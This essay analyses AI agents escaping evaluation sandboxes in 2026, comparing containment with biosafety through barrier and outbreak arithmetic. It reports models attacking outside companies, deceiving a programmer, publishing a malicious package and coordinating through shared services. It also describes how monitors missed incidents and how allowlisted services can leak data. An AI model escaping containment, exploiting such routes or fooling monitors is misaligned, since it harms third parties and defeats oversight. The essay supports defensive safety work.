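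OpenAI's delay had a different cause, because its staff saw warnings in May, June and early July. Better detection would help only if the people who received an alert had the authority and a strong enough reason to stop a test. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. The company also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. Without a change in how staff respond, though, that alert might not have stopped the test either.

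### Fault in the environment or in the model?

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* separates sandbox escapes from other out-of-scope behaviour, much as Anthropic did. The models at AISI and Irregular went through paths that people had left open, though that doesn't necessarily make those people solely responsible.

Anthropic took roughly that view in July, when it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) Claude had written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that the model believed this. In September Anthropic withdrew much of that interpretation after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with added signs that the internet was real. The model more often acknowledged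 that it might do harm, but its actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the fault as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

When Anthropic reran the research model, the attack continued in most cases. The model's original decision to stop, which Anthropic had cited in July as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models, may therefore have been luck. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic also found that one kind of automated monitor would have missed the original incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

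Other accounts put more weight on the environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) attributes the cases at Irregular to a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

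OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, and says its controls were too weak for models this capable. Its investigation found that training had contributed, because agents had sometimes been rewarded for probing the systems around them. This probing became more common during one training run. Fixing the network would not have removed the behavior. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

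AISI's critics disagree with one another. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some thought that, particularly after the Hugging Face attack, the models obviously should not have had open internet access. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) treats the institute as the attacker, saying that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies". Other critics objected to the phrase "rogue AI", arguing that evaluators who tell a model to hack shouldn't be surprised when it does.

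The last objection is strongest for Irregular's tests, where the prompts set no limits and wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. It is weaker for AISI's tests, because AISI had told the agents which simulated networks to attack, and inventing people to deceive a volunteer programmer is very different from that task. It is weakest for OpenAI's agents, which described the attack as out of scope in their own reasoning.

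AISI's figures can roughly separate the two explanations, because all seven models had the same open internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models took none in 44. If open internet access were the only cause, the actions should have been spread more evenly across the models. The comparison is imperfect because later agents used what earlier ones had left behind and some prompts were faulty, but it suggests that the environment determined what the agents could reach and that the models differed in how readily they exploited it.

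All of these organisations have an interest in how the incidents are explained. A developer would rather blame a faulty network than a reckless model, and a testing company would rather admit to a misconfiguration than a broken sandbox. AISI's job is to discover dangerous behaviour, so it can present its own lapse partly as a discovery. AISI says it intends to work with METR on an independent review. Anthropic has already signed an agreement that gives METR an initial eight weeks, access to staff, and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which is considerably more than METR had at OpenAI.

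## How much protection does partial isolation give?

OpenAI's network controls stopped one agent from reaching the internet directly from its virtual machine, so the agent reached it through the package store instead. Partial isolation can fail in this way, but a barrier that sometimes fails may still be worth having. Simple arithmetic shows when it is, though good numbers for the calculation are rare.

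### One shared service joins two networks

A laboratory can be drawn as a map with a dot for every room, container, computer, person and outside service, and a line between two dots wherever something can pass from one to the other. The artefact can get out if a chain of lines leads from its dot to any dot outside, however many other lines are missing.

Suppose 1,000 containers have no links to each other or to the internet, so no two can exchange anything. Engineers then connect one package store to every container and to the internet. Each container is now two steps from every other container and from the internet. The engineers still block all 499,500 direct links between containers and all 1,000 direct links to the internet, but there is now an indirect path through the store.

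Closing the links has some value because it forces everything through one program. If that program passes only what it should, the artefact can't use the path. A single crossing point is also easy to watch, and staff can cut every path at once by switching the program off, as OpenAI did on 5 July.

Some connections are easy to leave off the map because they exist only part of the time. A USB drive can carry files between two computers without ever being plugged into both at once. An autoclave's two doors never open at the same time, but bags still pass through it, and only the heat treatment inside makes that safe.

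The map of connections also extends beyond the laboratory. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The model first needed an account with the package registry, which required an e-mail address, which in turn required a telephone number. Claude looked for a free number, then tried to get money to pay for one, and finally found an e-mail provider that didn't ask for one. The package later ran at a security company that Claude didn't know existed and that nobody would have mapped in advance. It ran there because the company's scanner apparently treated packages from the registry as safe to install.

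### Two barriers with a shared weakness

Suppose that two barriers each fail 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000. In practice one fault may defeat both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides, credit the most widely used way of allowing for this to K. N. Fleming, who introduced it in 1975. His beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of each barrier's failures come from causes that defeat all the barriers at once. If each barrier fails with probability Q, two barriers fail together with probability

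((1 − β)Q)² + βQ.

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.000081 and the second is 0.001. The total is about 1 in 925, nearly 11 times the rate for independent barriers. Shared causes account for more than 90% of that total.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two barriers fail together | Three barriers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
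| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30% | 1 in 328 | 1 in 333 |

If the barriers fail independently, adding a third reduces the joint failure rate by a factor of a hundred. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the third barrier reduces that rate by only about 7 per cent, and the laboratory would do better to look for the shared cause than to buy another barrier.

Engineers often choose β with a checklist. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and the devices that act on their signals. An older checklist gives up to 30 per cent for a system with the worst rating on every question. Both checklists are for industrial equipment, so any value for a biological safety cabinet or a sandbox is a guess.

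The beta-factor model also tends to overestimate how often three or more barriers fail together, because it treats every shared cause as defeating all of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a more detailed model that separately counts failures of two components out of three and failures of all three. Suppose that one failure in ten is shared, and that half of the shared failures defeat two barriers and half defeat all three. Three barriers then fail together about once in 2,000 by the NRC's formula, half as often as in the table. The NRC still considers the simpler model useful where data on shared failures are scarce, as they usually are for containment.

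Barriers can fail from the same cause when they have the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. Using different designs helps, but those designs may still have parts in common. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, one set of emergency water pumps ran on electric motors and another on a steam turbine. The NRC records that in 1998 pumps of both kinds failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid mixing designs because a more complex system gives maintenance staff more chances to make mistakes.

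Mistakes such as the wrong label at Dugway can be a shared cause of failure, just as faulty equipment can. The problem is worse if the artefact searches for flaws in its containment. The beta-factor model assumes that failures happen by chance, but an AI agent that finds a flaw in one container can use it on every identical container it reaches.

### Repeating a small risk

If each run of an experiment has a probability p of causing an escape, the chance of at least one escape in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 independent runs would have about a 35 per cent chance of at least one incident, and 16,300 runs would have an even chance.

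But the runs were not independent, because four of the six involved attacks on the same company and all six took place in environments from Irregular. Anthropic reports that the runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the model had many opportunities in each.

Suppose instead that one test environment in 100 has an open connection, and that a model in an open environment attacks an outside system once in 235 runs. The average is again 1 in 23,500. If a laboratory does all 10,000 runs in a single environment, the chance of an incident is only about 1 per cent, but if that environment is open, the laboratory should expect more than 40 incidents. If it spreads the runs evenly over 100 environments, the chance of an incident is about 29 per cent. A laboratory that knows only the average rate can't tell which of these situations it is in.

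Even 1 in 235 may be a large underestimate for an open environment. In Anthropic's simulated version of the package incident, even the newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time. At that rate, ten independent runs would have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one such action. Checking the connection before the first run would therefore prevent far more harm than using a slightly better-behaved model.

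### From one escape to an outbreak

A pathogen that escapes a laboratory doesn't always start an outbreak, because the first person infected may not pass it on. Epidemiologists measure how well a pathogen spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune.

In the simplest branching model, an infected person either infects somebody else next or stops being infectious. If R is 3, infecting somebody is three times as likely, so the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. Let q be the chance that a chain of infections starting from one person dies out. The chain ends immediately with probability 1/4. Otherwise there are two infected people, and both of their chains have to die out, which has probability q². Therefore

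q = 1/4 + (3/4)q².

The solutions are 1 and 1/3, and the smaller one applies whenever R is above 1. A single escape therefore dies out one time in three and becomes established two times in three. More generally, the chance of dying out in this model is 1/R.

Uneven transmission lowers the chance that an outbreak becomes established. Suppose that nine people in ten infect nobody and the tenth infects 30 others. R is still 3, but the equation becomes q = 0.9 + 0.1q³⁰, which gives about 0.905, so the pathogen becomes established less than one time in ten. An outbreak that does take off grows very fast, because it begins with somebody who infects 30 people. SARS spread unevenly in 2003, with a few patients infecting dozens of others and most infecting nobody. This may partly explain why the infected workers in Singapore and Taipei passed it to no one, although doctors also isolated them.

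Uneven transmission gives less protection if several people leave the laboratory infected. With five independent first cases instead of one, the chance of an outbreak rises from 67 to over 99 per cent in the simple model, and from just under 10 to 39 per cent in the uneven one.

Partial measures outside the laboratory can greatly reduce the risk of an outbreak. If vaccination or early isolation halves R from 3 to 1.5, the chance of an outbreak in the simple model falls from two-thirds to one-third. If imperfect measures bring R below 1, every chain of infection eventually dies out.

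### Two estimates for pandemic influenza research

Scientists have used this kind of calculation to argue about experiments on bird flu. The H5N1 strain has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom spreads between people. Researchers, including Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, altered the virus so it could pass through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers usually use as a stand-in for people. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work.

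Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause with an estimate of the risk that a laboratory would cause a pandemic. American laboratories working with the most dangerous listed pathogens had reported four infections at BSL-3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic, which a computer simulation had put at 10 to 20 per cent and simpler models at anything from 5 to 60 per cent. The wider range gives a risk of between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year.

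Their second source of data gave a higher figure. BSL-3 laboratories at one NIH institute recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, roughly one for every 100 years of full-time work. This implies a pandemic risk of 0.05 to 0.6 per cent for each full-time worker per year.

The estimate of deaths assumes that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of 7 billion people and kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected. The stated range is 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but the lowest inputs multiply to about 17 million. The 2 million looks like a slip, because the expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year follows only from the 17 million figure. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a summary by Daniel Rozell that repeats the 2 million.

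Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons why it could be too high or too low. Most of this research takes place in laboratories with more protection than BSL-3 requires, and a virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, so the infection rate for BSL-3 alone must be higher than 0.2 per cent.

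#### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier's *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) started from the same reports and concluded that his own laboratory, with ten workers, would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. He reached this figure by multiplying a series of reductions. For a laboratory of ten people, these reductions account for the whole difference between the two estimates, a factor of about 40 million. The objections in the table come from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

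| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduction in risk | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counting risk per person, and only infections with viruses | About 14 times | No evidence shows that virology laboratories have fewer accidents |
| Sealed cabinets, experienced staff, work in pairs | 10 times | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | About 3 times | Many workers behind the original figures already had vaccines or prompt treatment |
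| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times | The drugs may not work on an altered strain |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated and treated people | 100 times | Probably 5 to 8 times, and only with early treatment |
| Quarantine | 100 times | No data support the number |
| A virus adapted to ferrets rather than people | 2 times | The experiments were supposed to reveal the danger to people |

The most important assumption is that somebody will notice the exposure. The drugs, reduced shedding and quarantine together lower Fouchier's risk estimate by a factor of 50,000, and all three depend largely on this assumption. If one infected worker in ten notices nothing and goes home as usual, the measures can't reduce the total risk by more than a factor of ten, however well they work for the other nine. Fouchier's 33 billion years then shrinks to about 7 million. This calculation slightly understates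 the benefit of vaccination, which may reduce shedding even in people who don't know they are infected. But it has the same structure as the beta-factor model, with a missed exposure as the shared cause of failure.

Fouchier thinks an exposure is unlikely to go unnoticed, because staff and electronic sensors check his equipment. Lipsitch and Inglesby respond by citing a review of laboratory infections in which most had no identified direct cause. This suggests that people often don't notice the accident.

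They also object to how Fouchier interprets the absence of viral infections. He takes no cases in 2,044 laboratory-years to mean a rate below 1 in 2,044. By the usual rule, if nothing has happened in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95 per cent confidence level, which follows from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. For 2,044 laboratory-years the limit is about 0.15 per cent, not far below the 0.2 per cent that Fouchier wanted to replace. Many of those laboratories worked with bacteria, so the proper limit for viruses is higher still.

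The sealed cabinets in Rotterdam protect nobody if a worker carries the virus to another laboratory, believing it is harmless. If this led to an infection once in a million laboratory-years, and each infection had a 5 per cent chance of spreading widely, this route alone would cause a pandemic once in 20 million years. That is more than 1,600 times as often as Fouchier's estimate of once in 33 billion years. His estimate requires near certainty that the calculation omits no such route, and nobody knows enough about a laboratory to be that certain.

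Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, later accepted some of Lynn Klotz's criticism. He agreed that his factor of 10 for better containment needed further analysis, that some bird flu strains had no readily available vaccine, and that biosafety measures can't stop somebody from deliberately taking a virus out. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) had made an earlier estimate in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*.

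Fouchier is right that an average over ordinary laboratories probably overstates the risk in one with sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff. He also points out that researchers had done transmission studies for a decade without a recorded infection. But only a few laboratories did this work, so that record is weak evidence against a rate of 0.2 per cent a year. Both sides also had a stake in the answer, since Fouchier was assessing his own laboratory and his critics were arguing for a moratorium.

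#### Later estimates

The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific made a much more detailed assessment for the official US review. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports the firm's estimate as a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance per year that an accident in this type of research in the United States would cause a pandemic. The estimate covers the whole country, so it implies a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Even its low end is hundreds of thousands of times Fouchier's figure for his laboratory. The same article doubles the range to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year.

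Gryphon's staff were dissatisfied with the evidence available to them. Two of them called for basic research on biosafety itself in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017).

Small annual risks also add up over laboratories and years, as *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* points out. It counts 14 laboratories that were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air among mammals as of 2017. If each carried Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimated annual risk for ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be between 1.4 and 13 per cent. The number of laboratories is disputed. Klotz assumed 30, while Fouchier said in 2015 that there were just over a handful.

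### Precautions behind a trusted boundary

All these calculations rest on the assumption that people behave the same way whatever barriers they have. Some psychologists and economists think people take more risks when they feel protected, an effect they call risk compensation. In a well-known and much-disputed 1975 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that this offset the lives the equipment saved. Later researchers have mostly found smaller effects.

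An effective barrier does more harm than good only if it makes people much less careful. If it stops 90 per cent of accidental releases, people behind it would have to cause ten times as many accidents to cancel the benefit. If it stops half, twice as many would be enough. When people rely on a barrier that doesn't exist, for example because they wrongly believe a network connection is closed, it stops nothing, so dropping any precaution because of it only adds risk.

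The best laboratory evidence concerns this last kind of mistaken belief. Lipsitch and Inglesby examined the CDC's anthrax and H5N1 mistakes of 2014 and a third from the same year, in which somebody switched live and inactivated Ebola samples and may have exposed a technician. Each time, infectious material left high containment because staff followed the normal practice of moving safe material to an ordinary laboratory but were wrong about which material was safe. These incidents don't show that good equipment made the staff careless.

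The H5N1 incident is somewhat closer to risk compensation. Lipsitch and Inglesby say the CDC's report indicates that scientists based their decisions on the regulations for listed pathogens instead of judging the danger for themselves. A rule can replace people's own caution much as a wall can. Testing whether containment itself has this effect would require comparing how the same people work behind stronger and weaker barriers.

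The tests at Irregular fit the pattern of mistaken belief. Anthropic observes that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". The mistake also reached the models through the prompt, and Anthropic thinks a correct prompt might have changed what they did. Its later experiments offer some support for this. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, but Mythos 5 was much harder to dissuade.

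### When partial barriers work

Most laboratory work relies on partial isolation and does little harm. BSL-1 and BSL-2 rooms wouldn't keep out a determined intruder or contain a gas, but they are good enough for microbes that are mild or seldom spread through the air. Even among the more dangerous listed pathogens, none of the 11 American laboratory infections between 2004 and 2010 spread to anyone else.

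Partial barriers work best against passive artefacts. If a filter stops 99 per cent of a toxic dust, people outside breathe 1 per cent of what they would without it, and the harm usually falls at least in proportion. A second, similar filter reduces exposure further, provided that a single fault, such as a torn seal or a power failure, can't disable both.

A partial barrier against something that copies itself makes outbreaks rarer but no smaller. A laboratory that reduces its escapes from one every ten years to one every thousand years has about a hundredth as many outbreaks. Whether this is good enough depends on how bad one outbreak would be. It clearly is for a mild stomach infection, but it may not be for an influenza virus that could kill millions.

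Blocking most of the routes gives much less protection against an artefact that searches than against one that drifts. Closing nine routes out of ten stops most drifting artefacts, but an AI agent that can keep trying will eventually find the tenth, so closing the other nine only delays it.

Even a barrier that holds an agent for only two days protects the outside world if staff check the logs every hour and have the authority to stop the test. OpenAI's rebuilt package store held for less than 47 hours, but the company took another 12 days to discover what its agents had done.

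Partial isolation fails when an artefact can find the open route before anyone stops it. It also fails when a single escape is enough to cause most of the harm and the laboratory runs the risk thousands of times. Adding layers doesn't help if they all depend on the same program, person or belief. A barrier that doesn't work can make matters worse if people have given up other precautions because they trust it.

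## What does full isolation cost, and when is less enough?

The simplest defence against an artefact that searches for openings is to leave none. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, several security specialists recommended this when testing AI models with strong hacking skills. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that such tests should be "completely air-gapped away from the internet". *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, as saying that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore".

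Both companies sell security services and gain from stricter standards, but their advice follows from what happened. OpenAI had restricted its network, and its agents found the one service that crossed the restriction. But few laboratories go as far as an air gap. Full isolation takes money and time, leaves software out of date and keeps out people who could check the work. It can also make a test so unlike the outside world that the result means little.

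### Money, delay and old software

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, mentions the "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the company's repairs. Straight after the incident, OpenAI stopped every run on its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Engineers reviewed each job before letting it restart. For two weeks OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the post appeared. The post doesn't mention an air gap, which would presumably have cost more.

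OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million. Monitoring would cost the same on $20 million to $75 million of work, which a large developer could spend quickly. The case for paying for monitoring therefore depends on costs the experts' estimate leaves out, such as the delays and the damage to other companies. If the investigation were the only cost of an escape, a developer might reasonably skip monitoring.

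Anthropic has also committed staff time. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports that from early April the company moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy, and put this work ahead of research where necessary. The move began months before Anthropic discovered its own incidents.

Behind an air gap, somebody has to carry in every update and every package an agent might need. A laboratory can copy a whole package registry onto its own disks, but the copy soon goes out of date. If an agent needs a package that isn't there, it can't complete its task, and OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in much the same situation. The sandbox software also goes out of date, and a model with hacking skills may be able to exploit flaws that newer versions fix. It still couldn't get out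 of the building, but it could tamper with the grader or with another agent's work.

A large model can run behind an air gap. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had put a version of GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a network with no internet connection. The air gap protects the agencies' secrets, and they can tolerate a model that seldom changes, whereas a developer has to test new versions all the time.

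### Fewer people to check the work

Only people who can get into the building can use an air-gapped laboratory. Outside evaluators already work with limited access, information and time, and they have less of each when they can reach a model only at the developer's offices. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI and could not read most of the transcripts themselves.

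Outsiders can also lose access for political reasons. In a September letter, AISI said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. That summer AISI had seen an agent running on Mythos 5 try to slip malicious code into a public project, so it was well placed to check the next version. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

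That dispute was about permission to use the models and had little to do with network connections, but a locked building has a similar effect. If the developer's staff overlook a danger, nobody else can find it.

### What a disconnected model can't show

When a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound on the model's abilities. A failure proves much less, because the model might succeed with other tools or in another setting, and an air gap removes many tools.

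Human attackers look up documentation, download programs, search for leaked passwords and write to people who might be careless. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly by using login credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. On a disconnected network, they could have found only credentials that the testers had planted. AISI's agent would have had no volunteer programmer to deceive. A laboratory could run thousands of such tests and mistake the absence of strangers for evidence that a model doesn't harm them.

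How much an air gap reduces a test's realism depends on what the test measures. ExploitGym measures whether an agent can exploit a given flaw in a given program, and both fit on an isolated computer, so an air gap would probably have made OpenAI's test only slightly less realistic. But an air gap would spoil a test of what the model could do to a real company, whose weak points include its suppliers, its public code and its staff.

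AISI builds a substitute for the outside world. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that ordinary capture-the-flag exercises are too simple and seldom represent defenders who watch for intruders, so the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with various operating systems, a realistic layout and security software. Testers can also simulate outsiders. In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had seen the same kind of attack on GitHub in July, and could now study it without a real victim.

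Simulated tests take a lot of work and can go out of date quickly. AISI's staff had planned to use their most advanced cyber test for several months. According to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (TRT Haber), GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50.

A simulation also has to be convincing. In April 2026 AISI described an AI agent in one of its sandboxes that identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed part of the timeline of its research. The lack of an internet connection is also a clue that a model is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would outside. It may also attack more freely because it believes nothing in the test is real, as Claude's written reasoning suggested in the tests at Irregular.

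A more realistic test is worth the risk only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose a dangerous model always causes harm h when tested with open internet access. A closed test does no harm, but misses a fraction m of the dangerous models that the open test would catch, and each of those causes harm H after its release. The average harm per dangerous model is h with the open test and mH with the closed one, so the open test is better only if H is greater than h/m. The proportion of models that are dangerous doesn't matter, because a harmless model does no damage in either test.

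To justify open internet access when the closed test misses 30 per cent, the harm after release must be more than 3.3 times the harm during the test, which is easy to believe of a model with millions of users. If a good simulation reduces the misses to 3 per cent, the harm after release must be more than 33 times as large. Nobody has measured the miss rate, m, for a real test, and the filters on public versions reduce the harm after release, H. But the argument for open internet access gets weaker as simulations improve.

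### Repairs after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI says it designed its new network controls so that an agent that breaks one job or supporting service does not also gain access to the internet or another internal network. The old package store was one such service. The company has also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, which it does not name, and reduced programs' permanent permissions. It requires stronger sandboxes for software that a model's output could compromise. The strictest rules apply to all cybersecurity work and to everything involving Astra.

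Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored frontier training runs and internal use of its frontier models, and it left some tests with tools unmonitored. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If the defending model is closely related to the one it guards, they may share blind spots, which would be a common-cause failure.

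Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and its own tests for a shorter time. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments. Some of these were still closed in early September, pending manual review or updated monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Reuters reported on 31 August that the external tests had resumed, although Gizmodo found no resumption date in Anthropic's post.

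On 28 July AISI stopped all related tests and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It already had detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. Staff must now justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default. AISI is also adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October it published an update on the changes made and the work remaining.

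AISI has therefore kept internet access available for tests that need it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled access is at times critical because some scenarios become unrealistic without it. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, since the unnoticed connections were in its own test environments. OpenAI, one of its customers, said in August that it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access and how it agrees with them on when to stop a test.

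### A monitored gateway or no connection

US government guidance also allows a connection to outside services. On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, the agencies recommend a strict allowlist, which names the only outside services a system may contact, and a monitored gateway for the traffic. They also advise giving agents as few permissions as possible, using infrastructure only once, and expecting agents to find flaws and misconfigurations frequently.

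Several of the practices would have helped at OpenAI. Before restarting a test, staff should check that the allowlist, monitoring and shutdown mechanism work. They should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July without using everything its staff had learned, and agents got out again the next day. People should verify the key facts of an incident and cross-check them with models from a different family. The outside investigators had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of an attack it had taken part in.

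The practices apply to "uninstructed" actions, which excludes actions an agent takes because an attacker planted instructions. The distinction matters for reporting and legal responsibility, but a gateway has to stop both kinds of action. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST drew on established methods for handling cyber incidents and on its own experience of testing frontier models. Although the practices are voluntary, the lawyers expect them to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. Britain plans to go further and put the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses into law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

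An allowlist can fail if one service on it does more than its owners expect. OpenAI's package store was in effect an allowlist with a single entry, and agents escaped through it. AISI's agents used GitHub as a message board, and a realistic test might well allow GitHub. An agent can send information even to a service that only supplies files, through its choice of which files to request. If it can request any of 1,000 packages, each request conveys log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so 13 requests are enough to leak a 128-bit password to whoever runs the service.

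An air gap closes these routes and is easier to check, since an inspector can look for a cable or a radio. It would have prevented the incidents at Irregular. A gateway allows more realistic tests. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the security specialists were talking mainly about the strongest cyber models, while the ten practices cover a much wider range of agents. For a strong hacking model with its safeguards off, an air gap is the better starting point, and testers should have to justify using a gateway instead.

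### Guillotine

A gateway built into the computer could be much harder to break. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes hardware and software for running AI models that may be hostile. The design has four layers, called hypervisors after the software that runs virtual machines.

The lowest layer is the processor. A virtual machine and its hypervisor usually share a processor, and each leaves traces in components such as the cache, a small, fast memory. A program in one can sometimes detect what the other is doing by timing its own operations. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate processor cores, and no wires run from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model, read or change its memory, and switch it off. They can also prevent it from creating new code as it runs, so it can't rewrite itself.

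The next layer is software that handles every request. The model can't use a network card, a disk or even a graphics processor directly. It writes a request to shared memory and signals a hypervisor core, which examines the request, carries it out if it is reasonable, and writes the result back there. Mickens and colleagues want a mathematical proof that this software is correct. Writing such proofs is laborious, but researchers have done it for other small hypervisors.

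The physical layer lets administrators tighten the isolation in stages.

| Level | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Standard | It sends and receives through monitored channels |
| Probation | Administrators restrict some channels or record more |
| Severed | It loses every channel but stays on for inspection |
| Offline | Power goes off and cables are physically disconnected |
| Decapitation | The cables are damaged, so somebody has to replace them |
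| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment |

Seven administrators control the levels. Any three can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. If the model had an independent 10 per cent chance of talking each administrator into helping it, at least five would agree about once in 5,700 attempts. Their decisions may not be independent, because an argument that convinces one may convince the rest, but the rule is still much safer than trusting a single guard.

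The fourth layer is the law. Governments would require developers to run the riskiest models on such machines and would send inspectors to check the equipment, including the mechanisms that destroy it.

Mickens and colleagues describe a design for Guillotine but report no working system. Somebody would still have to make the chips, write and verify the software, and persuade governments to require it. The researchers accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, but give no figure. They also leave open how to detect misbehaviour, which may be the hardest part, since the machine can tighten its isolation only if something triggers the change.

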